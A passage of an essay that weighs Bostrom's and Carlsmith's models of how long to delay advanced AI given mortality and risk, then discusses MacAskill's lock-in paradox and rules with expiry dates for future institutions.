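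The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith puts the share of people who die each year at 0.75%, and Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies almost the same. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's model lengthens the best delay in this case from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. So even for someone who cares only about people alive today, a delay of several years can be worthwhile at a risk of 20% if safety research makes steady progress.

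Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. Bostrom leaves their interests for later work. In many of the cases he models, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### The lock-in paradox

A civilisation can't keep its options open just by refusing to decide. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. Assadi writes that a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent this, and that it is hard to see what else could. But a world government or treaty strong enough to hold back competition might also be strong enough to stop later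 generations from changing it.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, which he called the lock-in paradox. The same tension appears in his description of viatopia, which includes both a wide range of possible futures and structures that nobody can easily overturn.

Laws with expiry dates show the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a law that protects free elections lapses unless parliament renews it every 20 years, and each renewal has a 10% chance of failing. The law then has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewal votes. A permanent law would give better protection, but if it had a flaw, nobody could correct it. Jefferson's rule that all laws must expire has the same problem. It would itself have to be permanent, because any generation that was free to repeal it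 could bind the next.

In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill proposes locking in a process for making decisions while leaving the decisions themselves open. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which he sees as locking in a process of deliberation that left room for experiments. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because procedures favour some outcomes over others. Someone has to decide whether AI systems can vote, who speaks for future generations and how large a majority is needed to change the rules. Requiring three quarters of the votes lets just over a quarter of voters keep a mistake in place, while requiring a simple majority lets a temporary majority abolish the procedure.

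One reasonable compromise is to give the strongest protection to rules that let people correct other rules. Free speech and regular elections would then be very hard to abolish, while decisions about who owns a star system would expire unless people renewed them. Even the best-protected rules would need an amendment process, since the people who wrote them could be wrong about which procedures help people recognise mistakes.
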